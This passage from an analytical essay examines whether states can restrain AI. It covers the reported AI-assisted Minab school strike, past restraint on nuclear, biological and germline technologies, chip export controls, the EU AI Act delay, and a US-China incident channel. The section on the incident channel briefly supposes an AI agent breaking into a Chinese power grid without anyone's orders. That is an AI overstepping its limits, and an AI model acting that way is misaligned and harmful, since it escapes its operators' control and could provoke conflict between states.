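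By their accounts, the school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Some analysts had noticed the school's playground and its separate walls and entrances, but nobody had updated the main targeting database, according to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's software had included repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officers ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

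Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. This does not establish whether Claude had any part in choosing the school.

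Out-of-date records can lead to deadly strikes without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed old maps and databases. AI may have made such an error more likely in Minab by letting commanders attack so many places so quickly that they skipped checks. If the reports are right, the software recommended the target but also carried a warning against relying on old intelligence, which makes it hard to blame the software alone.

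In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's software in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm rose, but the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, and it has never disclosed which strikes used the software, so the increase may have had little to do with AI.

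Rivalry between states only partly explains the speed of the Iran campaign. Iran was not ahead of the United States in military AI. The Pentagon had chosen an "AI-first" strategy in January, and could have chosen to spend more time on each target. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so they don't get them. After the strike, the American command for the region tightened its procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The command could probably have done at least some of this before the strike.

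A structuralist would reply that the Pentagon has to prepare for a war with China, in which slow targeting might mean defeat. That may be why it bought Maven, but it is a poor reason for ignoring a warning about a target in Iran. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still fighting in November. Feldstein thinks leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

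### Three technologies that many states held back

States sometimes hold back. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Four countries had them at the time, and nine have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs but later dismantled them. Roughly 30 countries have at least explored building a bomb, so most of those that considered it stopped.

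Kennedy was warning about what could happen, so the gap between his numbers and today's doesn't measure restraint. Some countries also had little choice. The United States promised to defend West Germany and Japan, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their nuclear programmes. Many states with a dangerous neighbour and no reliable protector went ahead with theirs. This pattern fits the argument of Waltz's followers fairly well.

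Sweden fits the pattern less well. It had the scientists and industry to build nuclear weapons, it was close to the Soviet Union and it had no formal ally. It still gave up its weapons programme in the 1960s after a long public argument about cost and morality. Swedish leaders may have expected American help in a war, but they had no guarantee of it.

States without nuclear weapons also showed restraint much more often than states with them. Most countries did not acquire the weapons, while the United States and the Soviet Union together built up about 70,000 warheads. This history is therefore better evidence that a technology need not spread to every country than that its leading developers will slow down.

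Biological weapons come closer to a case of leaders giving up a weapon. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax, and at least 66 people died. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

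The treaty had no inspectors, so the Soviet Union could cheat for nearly two decades, and states could cheat on an AI agreement in the same way. But the American case is evidence against the strongest version of the compulsion claim, which is that those who abstain will not survive. The United States gave up a weapon while its main rival was building it on an enormous scale, and it survived the Cold War as the stronger of the two.

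Many countries also forbid human germline editing, which means changing an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants would inherit. A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly allowed it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China tightened its criminal law, even though it could have treated his work as a national lead.

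### Whether the technologies were tempting

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often societies have held technologies back. One reason is that abandoned technologies are less visible than those that spread. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, lists many possible examples in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), including human cloning, nuclear power and some medical research. Grace says American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

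These lists show that restraint is possible. They can't show how common it is, because they consist of technologies that people held back.

A state shows restraint only if it gives up something useful. Grace acknowledges that some banned weapons may not have been useful. The table roughly compares what states lost by abstaining.

| Technology | Advantage to a state that has it | What a state can rely on instead |
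|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Large and immediate | A nuclear ally, if it has one |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful, because they are hard to control | Nuclear or conventional weapons |
| Germline editing | Small for decades | Screening embryos for disease |
| Advanced AI | Possibly large, within a few years | Older AI, or an ally's |

The United States gave up little when Nixon renounced biological weapons. They act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The United States also had reason to discourage a cheap weapon that poorer states could use against it. Countries that restrict germline editing also give up little for now. Editing might one day give a country healthier citizens, but they would take a generation to grow up. Demand is also small, because couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can usually have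 their embryos screened instead.

Most states have done without nuclear weapons, although the weapons were clearly tempting. Two conditions that don't hold for AI helped them. Inspectors can watch for enriched uranium, and a country can have nuclear power stations without having weapons. An AI model that writes a company's software may also be able to attack a power grid, so a state that gave up the dangerous abilities might have to give up some of the profitable ones.

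Strep A vaccines and nuclear power suit Grace's purpose better, because regulators restricted them despite their large benefits. Regulators could do so partly because no country expected that falling behind on vaccines would leave it open to conquest. If states come to see AI mainly as a source of wealth and health, they may restrict it too. Grace also argues that racing makes little sense if the technology is likely to destroy whoever builds it, but this removes the temptation to race only for governments that believe the technology is that dangerous.

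### When governments overrule companies

China's campaign against its technology companies shows how far a state can override capital. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have raised about $34 billion, more than any previous share sale. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months, which Beraja and colleagues describe as detention.

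In 2021 Chinese regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, removed the taxi app Didi from app stores days after the company sold shares in New York, and ordered companies that tutored children in school subjects to become non-profits. Investors in Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion. Lindblom argued that governments back down when businesses threaten to invest less, but for more than a year China's government did not back down.

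The Chinese government softened its stance on technology companies in 2022, when the economy was weak, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs. Lost investment was only one reason for the weak economy, which Covid lockdowns and a property slump had also hurt. The episode suggests that an authoritarian government can ignore investors for longer than Lindblom thought, but not indefinitely. Such a government may also hesitate to treat AI companies this way. Beraja and colleagues suggest that if it needs AI to control its population, it has a reason to protect the property of the companies that supply it.

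The American government also put power before profit, at least at first, when it restricted chip exports. In October 2022 it barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the limits, and a year later the government banned those too. Nvidia then made an even weaker one, the H20. In April 2025 the government required a licence for it, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. By August the Trump administration had agreed to allow sales of the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue.

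The US government first overruled Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world, by blocking chip sales to China, and later allowed them in return for a share of the revenue. Nvidia lobbied hard for the change, but it also argued that China would depend on American technology if it could buy it, which was an argument about power. Beijing meanwhile discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips, though many wanted to. Both governments were able to make companies give up money, but neither did so to slow its own AI. These cases are evidence against the claim that capital controls states, but not against the claim that rivalry between states compels them to use AI.

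The European Union is a different test case because its AI Act restricts companies to protect people. The law took effect in August 2024, with its rules to apply in stages. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. In 2026 lawmakers agreed to a delay.

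The Commission said that companies could not comply without technical standards, which were late, and that several countries had not appointed authorities to enforce the rules. It also wanted to cut costs and make Europe more competitive. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, and the American government had complained about European technology rules.

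The late standards would have justified a delay even if Europe had no competitors, and the Commission's original proposal would have let the rules start earlier if the standards were ready. But the Commission also proposed to lighten some of the duties permanently, probably because of competition, since the late standards do not explain a permanent change. The AI Act's bans, including those on some forms of surveillance, have applied since February 2025. The EU did less than it had promised, though still more than a government would do if investors could veto its laws. The Act has exempted military AI from the start, so it does not show whether European states would hold back where they fear other states most.

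### What the United States and China have agreed

The two leading AI powers agreed on one limit in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war and American policy already required a person to make the decision. The statement also included no way to check whether either side complied. A general could still rely on AI to judge whether an attack was under way, and that judgment might influence the president's decision almost as much as giving AI control of it.

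After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The two announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", while China used "AI". Economic officials had also discussed warning each other early about threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The next round of talks was due by November.

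This commits them to talk, but not to build less. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. A channel could still prevent a disaster. If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid without anyone's orders, Washington could explain this before Beijing decided that it was under attack. If Beijing could check the explanation, that would ease the security dilemma without requiring either government to trust the other's intentions.

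The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had nearly led to nuclear war. Less than two months later they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Each country could detect most such tests from a distance and could still test underground. The two superpowers did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, after they had built thousands more warheads.
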